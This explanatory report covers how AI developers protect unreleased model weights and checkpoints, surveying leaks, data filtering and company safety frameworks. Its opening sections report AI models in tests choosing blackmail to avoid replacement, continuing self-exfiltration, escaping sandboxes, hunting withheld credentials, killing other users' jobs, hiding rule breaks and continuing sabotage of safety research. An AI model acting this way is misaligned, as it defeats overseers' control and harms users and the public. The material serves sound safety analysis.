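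The tests were artificial. Most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and Anthropic attributes the results largely to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful instructions. Nobody repeated the tests on the final model, but Anthropic believes, based on similar scenarios of its own, that the final model behaves roughly like other released models.

The final Opus 4 also showed such behavior. In a fictional scenario where its only options were blackmail or being replaced, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when its replacement shared its values. When it was led to believe it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it usually continued. Anthropic started training against this only very late, so most of the problem remained at release.

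Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited number of partners in April 2026, is a more recent case and provides more evidence from real use. Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on February 24, after a 24-hour review of its behavior. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. Nearly all, including all of the worst ones, involved earlier versions of the model.

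In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched a computer's memory for passwords and keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it shut down every user's similar jobs. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic found no clear case of this in the final version.

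Outside testers measured one kind of misconduct directly. They gave the model a record of earlier work in which an AI agent had taken small steps to undermine safety research, and checked whether the model continued to undermine it.

| Model | Share of cases in which it continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 12% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
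| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |

Both Mythos checkpoints were unreleased, so the table shows improvement during training but not the final version's rate. When Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The testers never saw it start sabotage on its own, but they warn that it may have recognized that it was being tested.

Missing safety training is not the whole explanation for these incidents. Their number also depends on how widely and for how long staff used each version. Anthropic also found that even the early versions took unwanted actions less often than Opus 4.6, a model already on the market. When they did misbehave, they were skilled enough to do more damage, and staff had given them more freedom. The company admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them internally.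 Its automated tests poorly imitated long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred.

Stronger protection of the stored files would not have prevented any of these incidents. The relevant precautions limit what a running model can reach, such as passwords, outside websites and other people's computing jobs. They need to be in place before staff first use a snapshot as an agent. Misconduct by an unreleased model can also harm people outside the company, as in the hack of Hugging Face.

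### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can build one kind of safeguard into the base model by removing dangerous material from the training data. The model never learns the material, so it doesn't need to refuse requests for it. Every checkpoint from the run has this safeguard, including the earliest.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. A program first searched the training documents for a list of technical terms. In the strictest version, it discarded every document with at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the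 computing used for training.

The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about relatively harmless biology related to weapons work. The models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

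The filtered models could still use the missing information about as well as the unfiltered ones if a prompt included a passage containing it. No defense in the study withstood further training combined with such a passage in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt than ordinary ones.

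Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10,000 steps costs about $50, and that anyone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. The data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that their biology material came from a project that spent over $200,000 on datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. A small group of amateurs might never manage it, though a state with its own weapons scientists would have little difficulty.

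In biology, some of the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues filtered virus proteins out of the training data for models that work with proteins instead of text. This made the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, noticeably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Training on the missing proteins restored this ability for at most $80 of computing.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to make models know less about a subject by removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The effect grew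 with model size, which is encouraging for frontier models.

But a model that knows very little about a subject may still learn it quickly. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text it took to bring filtered models up to the level of an unfiltered one. It also tested combining filtering with suppression, which adjusts the model every 50 steps during pre-training to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter removed. The table shows how many million tokens it took to undo each safeguard.

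| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Words and phrases filtered | Documents filtered, then knowledge suppressed after training | Documents filtered, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training made the largest model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering alone did, with little loss of general ability. The barrier is still tiny, because retraining takes 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model trained on. At the chip speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that would take one GPU less than a minute. The figures are also based on how well the model predicts medical papers, an ability that is easier to restore than answering hard questions. That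 may be partly why they are so much lower than O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens.

Partly filtering a model's training data may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared the model with a similar one trained on the full amount. Casper and colleagues infer that the effectiveness of filtering depends heavily on how thorough it is. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge.

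### What filtering means for each checkpoint

If a developer thoroughly filters a subject out of the training data from the first step, an early checkpoint contains no more knowledge of it than the released model does, so the usual worry about missing safeguards doesn't apply to that subject. The developer still has reason to protect the weights, because a capable thief could fill the gap with few resources, and because filtering doesn't remove hacking or other skills it didn't target. Filtering helps most against people who could run a leaked model but couldn't obtain the missing material or train on it.

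If the developer doesn't filter the pre-training data, the model learns dangerous knowledge that stays in every later copy. Suppressing that knowledge just before release changes only the released version and leaves the older checkpoints on the company's servers unchanged. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that such late suppression adds very little protection even to the released version.

Some methods deliberately produce two models from one training run, one with dangerous knowledge and one without it. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates this knowledge in a small part of the weights, so that the developer can remove that part before release and keep the complete model for trusted users. The complete model and every checkpoint from before the removal then need stronger protection than the released model.

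Filtering also leaves the developer with a collection of the documents a thief would need to undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs. If a company stored this collection next to its checkpoints, a thief who stole both would already be past the main obstacle.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much a developer's data filtering reduces risk. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier companies mention filtering, but that none explains precisely what it removed or how well the filter worked. A model can also be dangerous despite filtering. Anthropic uses several methods to clean and filter its training data, yet it judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

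### The special case of helpful-only models

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most an attacker could get from the public model by tricking it.

The value of such a model to an attacker depends on the attacker's skills and access:

| Who has access | Base model | Helpful-only model | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief with the weights who can train models | Needs post-training, which is expensive | Ready to use | Ready after cheap removal of refusals |
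| A thief with the weights who can only run models | Answers indirectly and is poor at long tasks | Ready to use | Refuses many harmful requests |
| Someone who can only send requests | Answers indirectly and is poor at long tasks | Answers harmful requests | Refusals and outside filters both apply |

A helpful-only model saves a skilled thief about a day of work compared with the released model, which is a weak reason to store its weights at a higher security level. The difference is large for everyone else, and largest for people who can only send requests.

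Access to helpful-only models can spread beyond the few people testing for weapons risks. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6 to grade about 1,000 test conversations with Mythos Preview, a job that needs a model that doesn't refuse to process unpleasant material. Each use like this adds staff, automated systems and stored passwords through which someone could reach the model.

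The most useful protections therefore control who can send requests. A developer can approve users one by one, record everything they ask, and give access only for the length of a test. It can keep its external filters on for jobs such as grading and switch them off only for tests that require it. Because removing refusals takes few resources, it can also delete each helpful-only model after testing and make another from the main model when needed.

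## How unreleased models have leaked, and who holds copies before release

Developers have sometimes failed to control who can send requests to a restricted model. In three known cases from 2025 and 2026, outsiders could use such models from Anthropic or from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Two earlier leaks put the weights of models from Meta and Mistral online, where the developers could not take them back.

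### Leaked weights

Around January 28, 2024, an anonymous user posted the weights of an unknown model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed within days that it was a Mistral model and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, as VentureBeat reported.

Mistral had finished the model and shared it with selected customers but had never published it. The company had built it in a hurry by training Meta's Llama 2 further, and pre-training had ended about four months before the leak. Mensch called it an old model, but in early users' tests described by The Decoder, it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published.

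The leaked copy was compressed, with its weights rounded to fewer digits, and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy to its recipient. Neither feature limited the damage, because users soon converted the file back to the usual number format and a watermark doesn't stop anyone from running a model. Mensch apparently didn't ask for the files to be taken down, and only suggested in a comment that the poster credit Mistral.

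Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked in 2023. Meta gave the weights only to people it approved, to limit misuse. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, a user of the web forum 4chan then shared them as a torrent, which people download from one another, so no single website can stop it from spreading. Meta had already announced this model, so the leak is weaker evidence of how well companies protect secret models. But both companies had sent full weights to outsiders and had to trust them not to pass the files on.

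### Leaked access

In early 2025, an xAI employee accidentally published an access key, a long password used by programs, on the code-sharing site GitHub, where it stayed public for about two months. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private models. They included an unreleased version of xAI's chatbot Grok, a research model still in development, and models apparently trained on data from Musk's other companies. The key let people query the models but not download them.

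GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed passwords, had warned the employee on March 2. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to file a report through xAI's reward program for security flaws, and a few hours later the page with the key disappeared from GitHub. Removing the page doesn't stop someone who has already copied the key from using it, so the developer also has to cancel the key. In July 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported that a US government employee had published another xAI key, which gave access to more than four dozen models.

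The Mythos case of April 2026 involved a finished model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, based on documents and an unnamed source, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how they got in. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with a guess about where the model was hosted, based on information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training work. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared.

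Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems, according to a company statement reproduced in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). Neither Bloomberg nor Anthropic reported that weights were stolen.

A month earlier, Anthropic had exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents through a wrong setting in its publishing software. Some described an unreleased model that the company was already testing with selected customers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. The documents did not give anyone access to the model, but potential thieves could learn from them that it existed and was unusually capable. A model can also cause an incident without being leaked. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model after the model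 escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

After a developer shuts off leaked access to a model, users still have the answers they collected, including any working attack code, and a rival could train its own model on those answers. But they can't ask new questions, and the developer can check its records to see what they asked. It would have no such records if the weights had leaked.

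### Thefts that would stay secret

These cases became public because the people who leaked weights posted them openly, GitGuardian searches for exposed keys as a business, and someone talked to Bloomberg. A state that copied a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never notice.

The lack of a publicly confirmed state theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. If each theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would still be a 59% chance that the public had heard of none after five thefts. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, went much further and said that if a random online group could reach Mythos, China already had. That is a guess about access to the model, which doesn't imply theft of its weights, because a contractor's login doesn't necessarily lead to the servers that store them.

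The known cases also provide little evidence about intermediate checkpoints. Companies usually give customers finished models, so leaks by customers will mostly involve finished models. Someone who stole a half-trained model to finish training it would have no reason to post it on a forum.

### Who can reach a model before release

Five groups may use an unreleased model, and each has different reasons to want the weights:

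| Who | What they could do only with the weights | What they can do through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the developer | Work on the model anywhere, without the company's controls | Most experiments, if the interface also accepts training jobs and shows the model's internal calculations |
| Cloud providers | Run the model for customers themselves | Resell access to a model that the developer runs |
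| Early customers | Keep private data on their own machines, or work offline | Almost any trial of a product |
| Outside evaluators | Modify the model without the developer knowing what they are testing | Question several versions, with filters on or off, and request extra training |
| Government testing bodies | Use the model on networks with no outside connection | Most tests for dangerous abilities |

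Researchers have had more freedom with model weights than they need. In May 2025, Thiergart said that AI developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though the practice would probably decline. The data center's monitoring doesn't cover a copy on a laptop, and someone can carry the laptop out of the building. Thiergart also mentioned a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 documents about chip design.

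Cloud providers are the hardest group to exclude from access before release. A developer that trains on rented machines stores its checkpoints in the provider's data center from the first save. Providers may also run the finished model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page shows that Anthropic operates Claude itself on Microsoft's platform and on some Amazon and Google services, while Amazon and Google operate it on others. A provider that runs the model needs a working copy on its own machines, and must receive it before launch day if sales are to start then. Encryption can limit what the provider's staff can see, but the developer still depends on the provider's security.

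Early customers rarely need a copy of the weights. Mistral handed over weights and permanently lost control of them, whereas Anthropic could still shut out intruders after giving about 40 companies access to Mythos Preview. A large trial is still risky. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and called a leak nearly inevitable. If 2,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing their access on, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. A developer can reduce this risk by tying each login to a named person and a particular device.

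Outside evaluators often need more than a chat window, because they may need a helpful-only version or want to see how the model behaves after more training. The developer can run that training on its own machines and let the evaluators test the result, but this makes the evaluation less independent, because the developer can see every test and the evaluators have to trust that they are testing the right model. Giving them the weights would solve this, but it would make a small testing organization as attractive a target as the developer, probably with a much smaller security budget.

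Governments can have a better case for holding a copy. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, cites a US official who said that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified systems. Classified networks normally have no connection to the public internet, so a government that wants to use a model inside one may need the weights there. The government could receive the weights on sealed hardware that decrypts them only while the model runs, and return the hardware after the test. For ordinary pre-release tests, such as checking whether a model helps with weapons, an interface with the filters switched off is usually enough. Government employees can also leak access, as happened with the second xAI key.

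### Keeping and deleting old checkpoints

Copies also accumulate after a training run ends. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It retired eight models in 2026, from Claude Opus 3 in January to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, so its collection of stored weights is growing quickly.

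Anthropic says it made the promise partly because researchers can learn from old models and some users are attached to them. Some Claude models also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and the company hopes models will find retirement less concerning if it isn't final. Its most speculative reason is that models might have interests of their own that matter morally.

Storing the 2 terabytes of weights from the hypothetical one-trillion-parameter model would cost about $40 a month at two cents per gigabyte, a typical monthly price for cloud storage. Keeping a model available to users costs far more, and Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Anthropic still kept Opus 3 available to all paying users of its chat service after retiring it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

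A retired model that still answers users has to be on working servers, but one that nobody uses can be encrypted and stored offline, with the key divided between several people so that no employee can decrypt the model alone. Retrieving it would take longer, but that hardly matters for a model that someone may want once a year. Anthropic can therefore keep its promise and still protect such models very strongly.

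In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights until they are safe to release. That would also help security, because a failing company may lose its security staff while the weights are still valuable.

Anthropic's promise does not mention intermediate checkpoints. An early version that many employees used for weeks, as happened with Mythos Preview, might count as being in significant internal use. Most checkpoints would not, and the case for keeping all of them is weaker. A developer needs the latest few in case training fails. It may also want a sparse series to study when an ability or unwanted behavior appeared, or to investigate an incident. Storing a thousand full checkpoints of the invented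 model, at 14 terabytes each, would cost about $280,000 a month, and all of them would need protection.

A sensible policy would keep the final weights and a small research series, without the optimizer state, and delete the rest on a fixed schedule. Finding every copy is hard because test jobs and transfers between teams often duplicate checkpoints. Encryption also helps here. If every copy uses the same key, destroying the key makes them all unreadable, including forgotten ones, except any that someone saved in decrypted form. Cloud companies that run a model themselves also complicate deletion, because they set their own retirement dates.

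### How the danger of an old copy falls

An old checkpoint becomes less valuable to a thief as downloadable models improve. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page gives the downloadable Meta model's rank on an index that combines many tests. The model ranked second of 67 when it came out in July 2024 and now ranks 169th of 248. It scores 128, and the current best model scores 173.

OpenAI's GPT-4o also scores 128. It came out ten weeks before the Meta model, and OpenAI did not publish its weights. By this measure, someone who stole the weights on launch day would have been ahead of free downloads for only ten weeks, and someone who stole them before launch would have been ahead for longer. How long other models keep their lead depends on how close the best downloadable models are.

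A stolen model with an average overall score might still know more about dangerous biology than any downloadable model, especially if the makers of downloadable models filter that subject out. An old base model can also become more useful to a thief over time, because newer public training methods may bring out more of its ability. A model that could help kill many people is still dangerous when another model can do the same, though stealing it adds less to the danger.

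Age alone is therefore a poor reason to relax protection. A developer could instead give each stored model and the best downloadable ones the same further training, compare them on the abilities that made the stored model dangerous, and lower its protection only when it no longer has an advantage. The European Union's code of practice for AI allows something similar. Companies that follow it must protect a covered model's weights until they delete or publish them, unless anyone can download a more capable model.

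## When developers' own frameworks say protection must start

Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities the company looks for and what it will do if a model has them. Some laws now require such a framework, but the company writes it and can change it.

A framework usually covers both safeguards such as refusals and filters, which guard against misuse by people who send requests to a model, and security controls, which guard against theft of the model. The two can start on different dates, and for an unfinished checkpoint, the start date of the security controls matters most. Judging a framework therefore requires knowing what event triggers stronger security, whether intermediate checkpoints count, and what the company must do if the security isn't ready.

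### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a dangerous new one.

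A common summary of the framework is that High models need protection before release and Critical models need it during development as well. That is correct for safeguards against misuse but not for security. OpenAI writes that High models need "appropriate security controls as they are developed". The framework's more detailed list for High models points the same way:

| Area | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against the model's own misconduct |
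|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required, with no stage named | Before external deployment | None listed |
| Cyberattacks | Required, with no stage named | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI research | Required, with no stage named | None listed | None listed |

The opening sentence of the appendix on security controls links them to the deployment of High models, but the list itself applies to High models whether or not the public has access. OpenAI promises to encrypt data, separate its networks, limit each employee's access to what the job requires, keep security staff on call around the clock, and bring in outside auditors. One line requires strict limits on access to all models, including weaker ones. The appendix has no separate rule for checkpoints and no deadline. It also doesn't name the attackers that the controls should stop, so an outsider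 can't place the controls on RAND's scale.

An unreleased High model should therefore already have High security, but OpenAI first has to find out that the model is High. The framework mainly covers deployments, and OpenAI promises to run its standard tests before each one. An agent that only employees use is covered if it is a substantial step up in capability. An intermediate checkpoint is covered only if OpenAI selects it, which the company promises to do when its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The framework doesn't specify who makes these forecasts, how, or when. It does commit OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

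A footnote creates another possible gap. If OpenAI has found a model to be below High, versions that it fine-tunes or compresses from that model ordinarily need no extra measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This rule makes sense for a small product update, but it would be a poor one for a base model in post-training, which can add a lot of capability in a few weeks.

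OpenAI must delay the release of a High model if its safeguards aren't ready, but it has not promised to stop training the model if the security controls are missing. The rule for Critical models is stricter. OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls during development for any model that has reached Critical or that it forecasts will do so, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified those measures. It had not yet specified them when it published the framework, as the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out.

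OpenAI also keeps some discretion. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

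### What OpenAI has added since

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though its new models could reach High in cybersecurity, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg notice. This comes close to building security first by default, because a team that assumes its next model will be High has no reason to wait for a test result before preparing the controls. The assumption proved realistic in February 2026, when OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. But planning this way did not commit OpenAI to giving every checkpoint High security from the first day of training.

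OpenAI's clearest statement about unreleased copies is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new document's entry for unreleased model weights lists encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, detailed logs, and access controls such as approval by more than one person. OpenAI also limits who can reach the weights through an interface and how fast, and it restricts outgoing connections from the systems that run models.

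None of these measures depends on a High or Critical rating, so they should cover even an untested base model. However, the document's risk assessments apply only to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. An intermediate checkpoint could therefore have all the listed controls without anyone assessing whether they were strong enough for it.

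Both documents soon needed more work. In August 2026, after tests of its unreleased Astra model, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it classed Astra as Critical under the old definition on September 1, two weeks after announcing the rewrite.

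OpenAI has started to set some rules by comparing a model with an earlier one. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release, uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. Such a rule covers unfinished snapshots, and the developer doesn't first have to decide whether a snapshot has crossed a threshold. But the monitoring tracks only what the model does, so it would not detect an employee copying a stored file.

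OpenAI went further in September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to make it a rule.

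In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided protection into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse at scale. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, automatically stops a job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

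Protection now starts while the model is still in training, a change from a framework built around deployment. It mainly guards against the model's own actions. Cutting the training environment off from the internet also removes some of a thief's routes to the weights, but it does little to prevent theft by insiders or theft of backups and copies that the company has moved elsewhere.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, and its end

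Anthropic used to have a firmer rule about unfinished models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. Anthropic would test models during training and set its warning thresholds low enough to leave a margin before a model became dangerous.

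Version 2.2, of May 2025, retained the promise and added details. Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard if a model crossed certain capability thresholds, or if the company couldn't rule out that it had. The standard was meant to stop most criminal groups, corporate spies and state operations that don't target the company specifically. If Anthropic couldn't meet it at once, it could use an interim measure, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. It also had to monitor any new model in pre-training. If that model became as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until the standard was in place.

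That rule addressed intermediate checkpoints better than anything in OpenAI's framework of the same year, because it applied to a model halfway through pre-training and required a specific action. However, it took effect only after an earlier model had shown that the company needed stronger security.

Anthropic first applied the standard that month, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution and without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that these insiders included many employees who already had some access to the systems that process the weights.

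Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, dated February 2026, dropped the promise to stop training whenever safeguards fell behind. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under its own plans, Anthropic keeps its existing ASL-3 protections. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside experts review some of the reports. Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race to build advanced AI and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

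Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a rule that depended on a yes-or-no answer was hard to apply. Governments had done less than the company had hoped in 2023. No single company could provide some of the protections the strongest models might need. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors raced ahead.

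Critics replied that a promise is useful mainly when it is hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI progress. He welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever triggering a warning.

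The competitive argument against pausing is weaker when the pause is for security. Stopping training gives rivals time to catch up, but a rival that steals the weights gets the model itself. Even a company that cared only about staying ahead would therefore have reason to have security in place before training a strong model. Anthropic seems to accept this in practice, since it says it delayed pre-training a recent model for security reasons. But a company can stop a voluntary practice without telling anyone, which it can't do with a published rule.

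Anthropic has revised the policy since February, so anyone checking how the company protected a particular model needs the version that applied while that model was being trained.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. To get a warning before a model reaches one of these levels, the company regularly tests its strongest models and sets an alert threshold below each level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response.

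In 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though Google judged that it hadn't reached the critical level. The gap between the two gives the company time to strengthen its security. The faster the model improves, the less time the company has, and a large jump between two tests could take the model past both levels at once.

Google is also unusual in using RAND's scale, so outsiders can see which attackers it has in mind. Its framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that reach the critical levels for weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL2 is low for weapons because it is not meant to stop a well-funded criminal group, which could afford to finish training a stolen base model.

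These levels are recommendations for the whole field. Google argues that strong security at one developer achieves much less if others leave equally capable models poorly guarded. That is true of the overall danger from a given capability, because a thief will choose the easiest target. The argument is weaker when one company is ahead of all the others, because a thief who wants the strongest model can steal it only from that company.

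In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google planned for the possibility that a model would reach a warning threshold before defenses were ready. It would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching the critical level without suitable security. The 2025 version mostly leaves this case to each model's response plan. It does extend some reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could speed up AI research, so those reviews no longer have to wait for a public release.

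### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sorts models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. If Meta rates a model as high-risk, it withholds release, limits access to a core research team and adds protection against theft. If it rates a model as critical-risk, it stops development and limits access to a small number of experts. Stronger security can therefore start well before release. For critical-risk models, though, Meta promises to prevent theft only as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Commercial practicability is a large exception, because cost is the main reason a company might delay such security.

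xAI took a simpler approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It described its security as sufficient to keep a motivated attacker who isn't working for a state from stealing its critical model information. This standard doesn't wait for a test result, so in principle it covers a checkpoint from the day the company saves it. xAI's numerical limits, such as a maximum share of dangerous biology questions that a model may answer, concern a model's behavior instead. A general claim of this kind is hard for outsiders to check. The access key that xAI left public for two months earlier that year exposed no weights, but it is a reason to ask for evidence.

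Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, is more specific about timing. The company looks for early signs of dangerous abilities during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and runs deeper tests if it finds them. It protects models it rates as high-risk with security meant to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders. For critical-risk models, Microsoft admits that security methods need more work. It promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Of the frameworks from that period, Microsoft's comes closest to a schedule engineers could apply to intermediate checkpoints, although a test during pre-training only helps if the result arrives before the next big gain in ability.

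Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, calls for testing models during training and before deployment. If a model reaches one of Amazon's critical capability thresholds, the company applies stronger safety and security measures. If those measures can't adequately reduce the risk, it won't deploy the model until it has better ones. Under the framework, the company can keep training and storing the model in the meantime.

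### The frameworks side by side

Companies revise these documents often, so each row gives the version it describes.

| Framework | What starts stronger security | Intermediate checkpoints | If security isn't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reaching High; reaching Critical, or a forecast of it | Only if OpenAI selects one on the basis of forecasts | High: safeguards must precede release, but no promise to stop training. Critical: halt development |
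| OpenAI, May 2026 | No trigger for the listed controls on unreleased weights | Within those controls, but not clearly within the risk assessments | No pause in training specified |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A test result, including failure to rule out a threshold | Compared during pre-training with a model that already needs ASL-3 | Interim protection; pause training if the new model catches up |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The company's own plans and risk assessments | No general promise to pause a run | Delay only if Anthropic leads the race and the risk is significant |
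| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An alert threshold, followed by closer assessment | Regular tests of the strongest models, with no rule for each copy | A response plan for the model |
| Meta, February 2025 | A high-risk or critical-risk rating | Possible during development, with no rule for each copy | High: no release. Critical: stop development |
| xAI, August 2025 | No trigger; one general standard | No separate rule | No pause tied to weight security |
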